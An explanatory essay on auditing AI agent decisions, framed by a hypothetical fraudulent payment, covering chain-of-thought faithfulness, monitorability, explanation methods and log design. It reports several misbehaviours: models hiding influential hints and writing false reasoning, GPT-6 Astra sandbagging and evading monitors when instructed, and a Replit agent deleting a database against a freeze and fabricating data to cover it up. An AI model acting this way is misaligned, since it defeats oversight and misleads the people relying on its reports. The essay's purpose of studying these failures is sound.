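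Suppose the firm had approved its agent in January to draft payments, with a clerk checking every account number against the supplier's file. In June, the firm moved the clerk to other work and added the "confirm" button, but the register still described an agent that drafts payments. After the fraud, the firm could quote that entry in good faith, and it would be genuine but out of date. A tamper-evident log would not reveal the problem, because nobody had altered the entry.

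Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check of whether the system still influences the same decision with the same risks. She also suggests that model updates, new providers and new connections to other software should be possible grounds for reopening an approval. Her article is a short argument that does not test the proposal or explain how a reviewer would measure a change in the system's role.

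One possible measure is how often people change the agent's proposals. If an agent gets 1 per cent of payments wrong and its errors are independent, a reviewer who catches every error has a little under a 2 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 400) of approving 400 payments in a row without a correction. A reviewer who does so has more likely stopped looking or cannot see what is wrong. But a firm seldom knows its agent's true error rate, and an agent that makes no mistakes would also receive no corrections. To find out whether the reviewer is missing errors, the firm could insert a few wrong proposals that it knows the payment tool will block, and count how many the reviewer catches.

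Killoran and Park argue that complaints are another source of evidence, because people who blame an AI system may be reporting something true even though they are mistaken about who is responsible. When people complain that they could not change what the system decided, authority may have moved from staff to software without anyone recording it. The argument rests on earlier studies of blame, and Killoran and Park have not tested whether complaints reveal this drift sooner than an internal review would.

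### The case for rereading

An organisation would be wrong to settle the meaning of a decision on the day and allow no later account, because that would give the last word to whoever wrote the record, usually the organisation whose conduct is in question. The Lokken family's claim depends on a court looking behind denials recorded as a doctor's decision. If that first description were final, the case would be over before anyone had examined whether the doctors exercised any judgement.

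The SCHUFA ruling also reinterpreted a past practice. SCHUFA had for years called its product a score, and the court gave it a legal character that SCHUFA denied. Erpenbach similarly treats paperwork as evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it. Auditors must also be free to find that fifty payments, each in order on its own, together amount to fraud.

People harmed by a decision have the most to lose from a single fixed account, because they had no part in writing it. A patient's family may know that nobody examined the patient before cover ended, while the file may show only that a review was completed. If the rules treated the file as complete, the family would have no way to add their evidence.

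If investigators later find that the fraudster had broken into the supplier's mailbox, the firm will rightly understand the payment differently. But there should be limits on replacing the old account with a new one and passing the new one off as the original.

### A test for a new reading

Three conditions separate legitimate rereading from rationalisation in most cases.

- The original stays visible. A correction goes next to the old entry and does not overwrite it.
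- Someone dates and signs the new reading and states what has become known since the decision.
- The reading judges the decision by the standard in force when someone made it.

The firm's account of Okafor's payment fails the last condition because it relies on a version of PAY-3 issued a week after the transfer. It also fails the second unless a named person vouches for the claim that the agent "only recommended". If the firm had to apply version 2, it would have to admit that the payment broke the rule. Its claim that the agent only recommended would then raise the question of who chose the account.

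Both sides in the nH Predict case pass the test. The families and UnitedHealth have filed dated accounts under their lawyers' names, the original claim files remain, and both sides rely on the plan documents that applied at the time. Both should pass, because the test only makes the two accounts comparable so that a court can choose between them, and cannot determine which reading is true.

The standard "then in force" can include an interpretation given later. When the CJEU interprets a law, its interpretation normally applies from the date the law took effect, so OQ could rely on a reading of Article 22 that nobody had confirmed when the lender refused her. Clarifying an old rule is different from writing a new one and applying it to past decisions, but the two are harder to tell apart inside a company, where the same managers write and interpret the rules. A firm that claims version 3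 only clarified version 2 should have to show that it had applied version 2 that way before the loss.

The conditions should bind mainly the party that controls the record. A bereaved family should not lose a complaint because it failed to date a letter. Staff may also hesitate to put their names to an honest second thought if colleagues can use it against them later. Keeping reviews that look for improvements separate from disciplinary proceedings would reduce that fear, though lawyers might still obtain the reviews in a lawsuit.

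Later standards and hindsight have a proper use in those reviews. The firm can use version 3 and what it learned from the fraud to redesign the confirmation window and require a phone call before it pays a changed account. It can also apologise to Okafor for a window that met no sensible standard, old or new. But it cannot fairly use version 3 to decide whether Okafor broke a rule.

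## Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Staff who explain a payment after a fraud may fit their reasons to the outcome, and a log may also contain reasons written by the agent. Suppose the record of the €48,000 payment includes the sentence "the supplier was verified". The firm could cite it to show that the agent chose the account with care, and Okafor could cite it to show that there was no cause for alarm. Both would be assuming that the sentence is a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that actually produced the output. It may instead be a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason that was composed after the decision and did not produce it, and nobody can tell which from the wording.

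### How explanations get into a log

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates text in small pieces, each based on all the text before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model might have given the same answer without it.

A person or program can also ask the agent to explain an action afterward. The harness passes the question to the model with some or all of the session so far, and the model generates a plausible reply. The session contains messages and tool calls, but not the computation inside the model that selected the account. The model therefore reconstructs its reasons from much the same evidence an outside reader would have.

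The third source is a separate explanation method, a program that analyses a model from the outside. A firm might use one to find out which details of a payment raised or lowered the fraud score a model gave it. These methods work with a simplified picture of the model, which may be wrong for any case other than the one being explained.

### Early tests of reasoning text

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models hard reasoning questions that contained misleading features, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an answer credited to an authority figure. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

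*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether altering a model's reasoning changes its answer. The researchers used a large model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four, which means 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent, the model calculated 6 per cent and chose a wrong answer, so the reasoning clearly affected its answer to that question.

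Lanham and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning affected its answers much more on some tasks than on others. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so the model would usually have given the same answer if it had written nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may rely more on written steps when it cannot do a task without them. Larger, more capable models also produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Paying an invoice to the account on file takes little working out, so it is probably closer to the science questions than to the algebra.

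Two other tests checked whether the model was reasoning in ways the text did not show. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not using the extra length for unstated computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model did not seem to depend on information encoded in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning written after the conclusion was settled can still be accurate, so their tests can show that the text did not affect the answer but not that the text was false.

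### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic applied Turpin's idea to two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. With a more troubling class of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Brevity does not explain the omissions, because the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average.

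Extra training on difficult maths and coding problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a hint suggests that fish causes cancer, and the model argues this at length without mentioning the hint.

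Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes with planted hints are unlike real work. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer them without writing out their reasoning, and on harder tasks a model might be unable to leave out its real reasons.

Reasoning models still do better than ordinary ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The figure for R1 is 20 percentage points higher than Anthropic's, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of cues and the scoring.

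Young ran the largest of these comparisons, with 12 openly available reasoning models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and the training method predicted this rate better than the model's size did. Faithfulness had improved in some models, but to judge an explanation, a reader would need to know which model wrote it and how that model performed on this kind of test.

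A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A harness that saves only the final answer would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements. Young takes the gap to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, but the gap may also arise because answers are normally shorter than the reasoning and leave many things out.

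The measurements are uncertain. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user suggests the answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The test also applies only when a hint changes the answer, so researchers can't score a model that ignores hints.

### How far a monitor can read GPT-6 Astra

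Reasoning text can omit some influences on a decision and still reveal misconduct, for example if an agent writes out a plan to get round a restriction. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a reader can detect bad behaviour from the text. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, and developers rely on it when they use other software to read their agents' reasoning.

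Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what its reasoning text contains and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease". When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

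These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign that it concealed messages in ordinary-looking text. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so OpenAI's admission deserves some weight. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. An unremarkable reasoning text from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than the same text from Sol.

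### Reasons written to fit the action

An experiment on groups of agents shows how a log can contain tidy reasons that played no part in the decisions. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had copies of a small model act as analysts who either escalated or dismissed a security alert. Each reply contained a choice and a one-sentence reason. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to pick each action and drew the action at random from those probabilities, rather than using the choice in the reply, so the drawn action sometimes contradicted the reason.

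In 27.2 per cent of the 92,874 decisions in which other agents could see the reasons, the model's reason contradicted its action, and the software discarded the reason. The model then wrote a new reason to fit the action in 11.0 per cent of the 92,874 decisions, and the field stayed empty in the other 16.2 per cent. An agent that received these reasons would have seen no contradictions, although the model had written about one in eight of them after the action was fixed. Magistrali and Shani describe the replacements as post-hoc justifications.

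The contradictions arose from the way the experiment drew its actions, so the 27.2 per cent figure does not measure how often a payment agent contradicts itself. But the same replacement can occur wherever software sets the action before filling in a "reason" field. Unless the log marks which reasons were written after the action, a reader cannot tell them from those written before it.

An AI agent's account of its own actions can be unreliable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Lemkin, the agent then fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion (SFist, 2025). In messages he posted, the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked".

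The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored by rolling it back to an earlier version. He later found that the rollback did work, according to a post quoted by the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data.

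Lemkin could try the rollback and find that the claim about it was false, but nobody could test the claim about panic that way. People often write that they panicked when they apologise for a mistake, and a model trained on human writing can produce the phrase whatever led to the deletion. Replit's remedies did not depend on the claim about panic. Masad announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks and a mode that limits the agent to planning.

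### Explanation methods that work from outside

LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used explanation methods. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) explains LIME with the example of Steve, whose loan application a complex model rejects. LIME builds a simple linear model that also rejects Steve. It then reports the simple model's weights as the explanation, for instance that he would have received the loan with a higher income. For another applicant, Stacey, the simple model would have different weights, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

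SHAP divides the credit for a result among the inputs using a method from game theory. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the fare is $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, the fare is $15 and Alice adds $5. Averaged over both orders, Alice's share of the $20 fare is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats inputs such as income and debt like the passengers and the model's output like the fare.

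The limits of these methods are mathematical. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with the set of all models that a person considers possible. Learning the result for one case rules out every model that would have given a different result, which leaves a set they call F_predict. The explanation then rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if it makes the remaining set less complex:

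`Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)`

Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can match random labels. If the value doesn't fall, the remaining models can still behave in as many ways as before.

Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that €2,000 more income would have changed the result. If the model can be arbitrarily irregular, it might still reject the same applicant with €2,001 more. The applicant learns the result for one other income and can't infer it for any others. The explanation is useful only if someone also guarantees that the model is regular enough to support such inferences.

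| Method | What it reports | Uninformative if the reader knows only that | Informative if the reader also knows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes at this case | The model is a smooth (differentiable) function | Its slopes are small and change only gradually |
| Counterfactual | A changed input that would give a different result | The model is a smooth (differentiable) function | The output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in input (Lipschitz continuity) |
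| SHAP | Each input's share of the result | The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions | The tree has few levels |
| Anchors | A rule that is enough to fix the result | The model is a decision tree | The tree has few levels |

A developer can also strengthen the explanation itself by attesting that it holds for all cases close to the one in question. Günther and colleagues argue that without such information, these explanations are meaningless for complex models. They doubt that the current methods satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, though no court has adopted that view. Their proofs cover data in rows and columns, such as loan applications, and do not apply to a language model's written reasoning.

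### A defence from medicine

Critics of post-hoc explanations often argue that an approximation of a model's reasoning is only a rationalisation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that the methods only approximate, but argues that an approximation can still help people. Human experts' explanations also often differ from the process that produced their judgements, and others still rely on them.

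In a study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung lesions with help from an AI system. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced its result than with the black-box system alone. With the highlights, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with different inputs.

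But in other experiments that Hatherley and colleagues discuss, some explanations made people more likely to defer to a system, and in one study teams did worse with explanations than without them. The X-ray result is persuasive because the explanation highlights an area where a radiologist can judge whether there is a lesion. Okafor could not have checked an explanation of the agent's choice this way, because an account number does not show who owns the account.

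### Justification instead of explanation

Another reply is that a rationale can be evidence even if it did not cause the decision. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) treats accountability as explaining and justifying one's conduct to others who can question and judge it. People judge an official on the account the official gives, since nobody can observe the official's thoughts. The paper proposes auditing an AI system's rationales in the same way, without treating the system as a moral agent.

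Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, with one version of each trained on rules rewritten to favour breaking the norm. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as an assistant that finds out its user is hiding an addiction from a partner. The models trained on the rewritten rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, in wording that resembled the training data. Rationales can therefore help auditors trace a pattern across many decisions back to its source. However, the researchers already knew what they had trained the models on, and the method does not show what produced any single decision. Instructions given at the time of use could also override the pattern from training, so a pattern that auditors find may reflect the instructions instead.

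Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision are owed a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection he may have. That explains his action but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without any risk to patients. An appeals court similarly reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to find out what really moved the judge. A patient ranked low on a kidney waiting list should likewise be able to ask whether the ranking is fair, whatever went on inside the software.

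This argument is convincing for questions about policy, such as whether a ranking treats people fairly, but less so when someone suspects corruption or error. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court, even though a bribe is a fact about motive. The payment to the fraudster raises both kinds of question. The firm can judge whether paying a newly changed account was reasonable without knowing anything about the agent's internal process. But to stop the next fraud, it needs to know which message or file led the agent to the new account.

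A justification can also change after the event. Babic and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats the sickest patients first and then, after a racial imbalance appears, switches to treating the poorest first. They hold that the clinic should at least disclose the switch and its reason, even if the totals come out balanced. The firm made a similar switch when it judged Okafor's payment under version 3 of PAY-3.

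Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person who makes the final decision needs the system's reasons in order to be responsible for it. In their example, software used by Herbert, a personnel manager, ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants. If Herbert cannot find out that her race influenced the ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. Their argument also applies to Okafor, who could not responsibly approve an account without knowing why the agent had chosen it. But an unfaithful reason would make matters worse, because Herbert would think he had checked for discrimination when he had not. The message requesting the new account, along with a record of any phone call, would have served Okafor better than a reason composed by the model.

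### What "the supplier was verified" would prove

If nobody has altered the log, it proves that the harness stored the sentence. If the sentence also appeared in Okafor's window before the click, it is good evidence of what Okafor had been told, and it makes the decision to confirm look less careless even if no check took place. This is true whether or not the explanation was faithful.

The sentence is also a useful lead, because the firm can look for the check it refers to, just as Lemkin tested the claim about the rollback. "Verified" might mean that the supplier's name appeared in the firm's files, that the bank had matched the name to the account, or that someone had phoned. The first could be true and still worthless, because the fraudster used a genuine supplier's name. For the other two, the firm needs the bank's reply or a record of the call, and the sentence can't substitute for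 either.

An auditor could also compare this payment with hundreds of others. If the agent writes "the supplier was verified" as often when no check took place as when one did, the phrase is not evidence of a check. An entry that mentions something suspicious, such as a change of bank details on the day of payment, deserves immediate follow-up. If no entry mentions anything suspicious, that is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because models often leave out what influenced them.

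Even if someone did phone the supplier, the sentence would not show that the call affected the agent's choice, since the agent might have paid anyway. If the sentence was written a week later, when the firm asked the agent why it had paid, it could not have reassured Okafor, and the firm would have no more reason to believe it than Lemkin had to believe that a database was beyond recovery.

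## What a log entry must contain

A useful entry, written when the decision is made, records who checked the supplier and which account they were looking at. If the entry is only "the supplier was verified", the firm has to ask people for those facts afterwards.

Nian and colleagues start from the finding an auditor has to reach and work back to the records it needs. They write the finding in five parts:

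`V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)`

A log entry contains the action (s), the circumstances (c), whether the action complied with a stated rule (ν), who or what was responsible (r), and the protection of the record (σ). Each part depends on one property, or dimension, of the system's records.

- Action recoverability: the record holds every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes what surrounded the action, such as refusals, retries, approvals and handovers.
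- Policy checkability: an auditor can work out from the record alone whether the action complied with the rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the record traces the action from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it.
- Evidence integrity: a reader can detect later changes to the record.

A log can list every action and still be useless, so Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability with two numbers, coverage and fidelity. Suppose the firm's log has an entry for each of 400 payments, but each entry holds only the name of the payment tool and the time. Coverage is 100 per cent because every payment has an entry. If someone needs six fields to reconstruct a payment, fidelity is only a third because each entry holds two of them. The framework does not specify how high either number should be.

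### The entry for the €48,000 payment

The harness could have written the following entry that day, recording every fault in the payment. The times, numbers and versions are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026: proposed 11:40:02, confirmed 11:41:36, sent to the bank 11:41:38 | Did the approval come first? |
| Versions | Model and its dated version; harness 3.2; payment tool 1.8; confirmation window 1.4 | Which software acted, and what could it display? |
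| Inputs | Invoice 7731 (copy and hash); supplier file as read at 11:39, with the account changed at 08:17 that day | What did the agent have to go on? |
| Rule | PAY-3, version 2, with a copy of the text | Which standard applied? |
| Action | Pay €48,000 to the account ending 4471 (full number stored) | What exactly did the agent do? |
| Authority | No grant; a click on "confirm" from Okafor's account | Who allowed it? |
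| Shown to the approver | Amount €48,000; account not shown | What did the click cover? |
| Refusals and retries | None; the session's entries run from 1 to 19 without a gap | Did the agent try anything else first? |
| Responsible party | Approver: Okafor; checking the account: nobody named | Who answers for what? |
| Rule check | None run; the harness required only a click | Did anything enforce PAY-3? |
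| Not covered | Phone calls, who changed the supplier file, what Okafor understood | What must nobody infer from this entry? |

PAY-3 requires approval before payment, so one timestamp for the whole payment would not be enough. The versions matter because a provider can update a model without changing the name its customers use. Zhao considers how to check that a deployed agent is the one its developer documented. The auditor would have to match the model, its tool descriptions and each control, such as the approval step, to the versions in use. For Okafor, the version of the confirmation window probably matters more than the model's, because it determined what anyone could see before clicking.

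The firm can store an input in full or store only its hash. A hash is small and lets a reader confirm that an invoice produced later is the same file, but it cannot bring back a lost invoice. It also doesn't keep short or predictable data secret, because anyone with the hash of an account number and a list of the firm's suppliers can hash each supplier's account number until one matches. PAY-3 needs the amount and the account in readable form anyway. The firm may want to hold back other personal data, and Zhao suggests that records kept for checking should contain only the fields the check needs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed records with laws that limit the collection of personal data.

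Refusals are easy to overlook because they leave no effect in the world. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log held only the final email, an auditor could not tell whether it was a normal message or a successful attempt to get around the rule. If a log shows no retries, there may have been none, or the software may not have recorded them, as happened with SWE-agent. Nian and colleagues suggest marking where each phase begins and ends. Numbering the entries also helps, provided the harness numbers refused attempts too.

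Recording that nobody was named would have been useful before the payment as well as after it, because software can block a payment while that field is empty. The firm would then have had to decide who checks new accounts before paying the €48,000.

Recording this much need not slow an agent noticeably. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call and stores its name, details, output, time and policy decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Aegis recorded what carried out each call, but not the whole chain back to the person who began the task.

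### Leaving out the account number

Nian and colleagues treat a rule as a function of the log, with three possible results: comply, violate or undecidable, written ⊥. For a rule π, F_π is the set of fields the rule needs, and S_π is the set of steps whose records could supply them. F̂(s; L) is the set of fields about step s that a reader can recover from the log L. Then

`π(L) = ⊥  if some field f in F_π is absent from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π`

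The rule can be decided only if the fields recovered from all the relevant steps together include everything in F_π. If no step supplies f, which is in F_π, the rule cannot be decided.

To check a payment against PAY-3, an auditor needs the approver, the times of approval and transfer, the amounts approved and paid, the account stated in the approval, and the account paid. The relevant steps are the proposal, the confirmation and the transfer. Suppose the harness's log format has no field for an account number at any of these steps. The log then shows that Okafor, a named person, approved €48,000 before the money left. The approval may have stated the right account, another account or none, so the auditor cannot decide whether the payment complied. Logging more messages or events would help only if one of them contained the account. The bank's statement would show where the money went, but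 not which account Okafor saw.

The entry "account not shown", by contrast, is a recorded value that proves the payment broke PAY-3. A log format therefore needs a field for the account even when no account is shown.

The definition is slightly too strict, because it makes a rule undecidable whenever any required field is missing, even if the other fields already show a violation. If the log showed that Okafor clicked an hour after the transfer, the payment would have broken PAY-3 whatever the account. In the actual case, all the other fields are in order, so compliance depends only on the account. The result also covers only rules that a program can check, such as those about names, amounts and times. A rule against paying "suspicious" accounts would still need someone's judgement, however complete the log.

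Later analysis can sometimes recover a field missing from a log, but only if the missing information left a trace. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent's text a hidden statistical pattern, so that an auditor with the key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method identified the right agent less than 25 per cent of the time. The method might show which of the firm's two agents wrote the payment request, but it could not show what was in Okafor's window.

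### Scope statements and copies of the rule

The last line of the payment entry, which states what the entry does not cover, follows *AIREP*, a format that Abak (2026) proposes for records of individual AI decisions. Every AIREP record has a scope statement with two parts, `covers` and `does_not_cover`. The statement is cryptographically protected, so a checker can detect later attempts to widen or narrow it. With this protection, the firm could not cite the payment entry as evidence that someone had phoned the supplier. However, whoever writes the record also writes the scope statement, so a dishonest firm could still misstate the coverage from the start.

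AIREP also uses four kinds of record for what many logs treat as one event. A Decision records what someone or something decided, a Control records that an instruction was sent or received, an Execution records what the executor attempted, and an Effect records what an observer saw afterwards. A record of one kind does not prove that the next step happened. In the payment example, the bank's confirmation that the money arrived would be an Effect from an independent observer, while the harness's own "payment successful" message would come from the party that made the payment.

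The format compares a hash of the authorised action with a hash of the executed one, which would show if a payment tool changed the account after approval. But it could miss what went wrong in Okafor's case. If the harness computed both hashes from the agent's request, they would match even though no one had seen the account. The comparison protects Okafor only if the first hash covers what the window displayed.

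Abak warns that naming a policy is different from keeping a copy of it. AIREP requires a Decision to name its basis and allows a hash of the policy as supporting evidence, but it does not require a fixed version that someone could use to apply the rule again. An entry that reads only "basis: PAY-3" would lead a reader to version 3. Adding "version 2" helps only if somebody kept that version. Even a full copy may leave gaps, because rules depend on other documents. PAY-3 calls for a "named person", so the firm would also need the list of people who could approve payments on 14 September.

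Abak is an independent researcher, and the format is experimental. One outsider has written a program that produces records in an earlier version of the format. Another has written a checker for the current version, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. Nobody has yet tested an outside producer and an outside checker together on the same version.

### Recording reasons as they arise

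Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an institution's process for making a decision should itself record the reasoning as it happens, and that a summary written later is no substitute. This applies to decisions such as insurance appeals, which an institution may have to explain long after the staff involved have left. Drawing on the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, Seck holds that an institution's legitimacy depends on how it decided, under what authority and on what basis. Logs of prompts and outputs show what a system did, but someone must then reconstruct the reasoning from them.

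His design breaks a decision into nine kinds of step, including retrieving evidence, checking it against rules, challenging a conclusion and deciding how much human review it needs. Each step must produce an output with set fields. When a model chooses the next step, the software records the choice and the stated reason before that step runs. For a payment, the software would log the reason for trusting the new account before the money left, so nobody could adjust the reason to fit the outcome.

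A reason recorded early may still not be the real one. Seck's system partly avoids this problem by having software calculate some signals, such as the share of required sources that returned data, instead of asking the model how sure it is. For the payment, "required checks: 1; completed: 0" would be more useful than a confident sentence about verification, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself. Seck's benchmark of 11 insurance appeals counted wrong decisions and how many of them reached a human reviewer, but it did not test whether the recorded reasons were the real ones.

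### Fixing the test before anyone reads the log

Complete entries still leave room for argument if the parties choose the standard after seeing them. Zhao's remedy borrows from professional auditing, where a practitioner who is asked to vouch for a statement first establishes whether there are suitable criteria and whether the evidence will be obtainable. On Zhao's definition, a claim about an AI agent is auditable when four things are specified:

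1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and period that the claim covers;
3. the records required, obtainable from named writers;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit, and so is the firm's claim that a person approves every large payment. An auditable version of the second claim would be "Every payment over €10,000 that the agent made in September 2026 met PAY-3, version 2." The auditor would check it against the bank's statement, the harness's log and a log of approvals kept by the IT department. One payment that demonstrably broke the rule would contradict the claim. To support it, every large payment on the statement would have to match an earlier approval with the same amount and account. In any other case, the auditor could not decide whether the claim was true and would have to name the missing record.

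Okafor's payment contradicts this claim. If the firm had recorded the claim at the start of September, it could not have substituted version 3 later.

The verdict "undecidable" protects people from accusations based on gaps in the record. In Zhao's hypothetical email case, the server's log for one hour disappears when the firm moves its storage, and no surviving record contains the approval for an email sent in that hour. Calling this a breach would be a mistake, since the approval may have existed. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure. A firm could still benefit from losing an inconvenient log, and Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is incomplete.

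Whoever drafts the claim can also make it easy to meet. Zhao's rewritten email claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts approval in batches. A payments department could limit its claim to sums over €50,000 and pass without anyone examining Okafor's case. Publishing the four elements next to the claim at least lets a reader see what the claim omits. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

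### Replaying a decision

With the inputs, the rule and the action on record, the firm could try to run the decision again. This works well for the rule check. With the payment tool disconnected, the firm could feed the stored proposal and approval into a program that applies PAY-3, version 2. The program would reject the payment every time, because the approval does not include an account. Zhao gives a small example of exact replay, using a program that applies fixed rules to 1,187 agent configurations. A new run with the recorded version of every software component reproduced the earlier output byte for byte.

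Rerunning the model is much less informative. A model usually picks each piece of text at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same input can lead to different choices. Even if the agent would choose a different account one time in seven, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it would pick the fraudster's account in all of 20 reruns. The reruns indicate what the agent tends to do with these inputs, not why it chose the fraudster's account that morning.

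Developers can reduce the randomness, as Seck does for the step that sorts cases into categories, but a model on a provider's servers may still give different answers because small rounding differences can change the text. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the payment. If the agent now chooses the old account, the firm cannot tell whether the original choice was a rare accident or the updated model behaves differently. The supplier file may have changed too, so a rerun must use the copy from 11:39.

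A safer method is to replay the recorded session without calling the model again. The harness receives the stored model replies and tool results, and an investigator follows what it does with them. This can reveal a fault in the harness or the window, but it cannot reveal anything new about the model. It also requires every model reply to be stored, because the harness has nothing to act on where one is missing. Abak points out that recomputing a record's hashes only confirms that its contents match, which is not the same as judging the decision again.

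### Standards in draft

No finished standard yet sets out what an AI system's log should contain. The closest is a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). It became a final draft in spring 2026, and Zhao reports that it has been at stage 50.20, the final vote, since 28 August.

Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the logging duty in the EU's AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international document supplies the technical specification and the European one relates it to the law. Once the EU recognises such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The May 2026 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is mainly for providers. It covers events that point to hazards, possible substantial modifications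 of a system or problems after sale, and events that help deployers monitor a system. According to its contents list, log protection, life-cycle coverage and privacy share less than a page.

The German technology association VDE notes that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. A new supplier account that reaches the agent through a file could arguably count as either. The draft was awaiting approval in late September. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had announced that AI drafts with a positive result in public consultation could skip the usual formal vote, leaving the comments for the next version. If that applies here, a request for an extra field could miss the first edition.

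The IETF's work is closer to agents that make payments. Its working-group draft on agent identity calls for versioned policies, but lets each organisation decide what a policy contains and how to test compliance. Abak has submitted a separate individual draft, which the IETF has not endorsed. It would require separate evidence for each of four steps: sending an instruction, receiving it, acting on it and observing the result. It does not define a format for that evidence.

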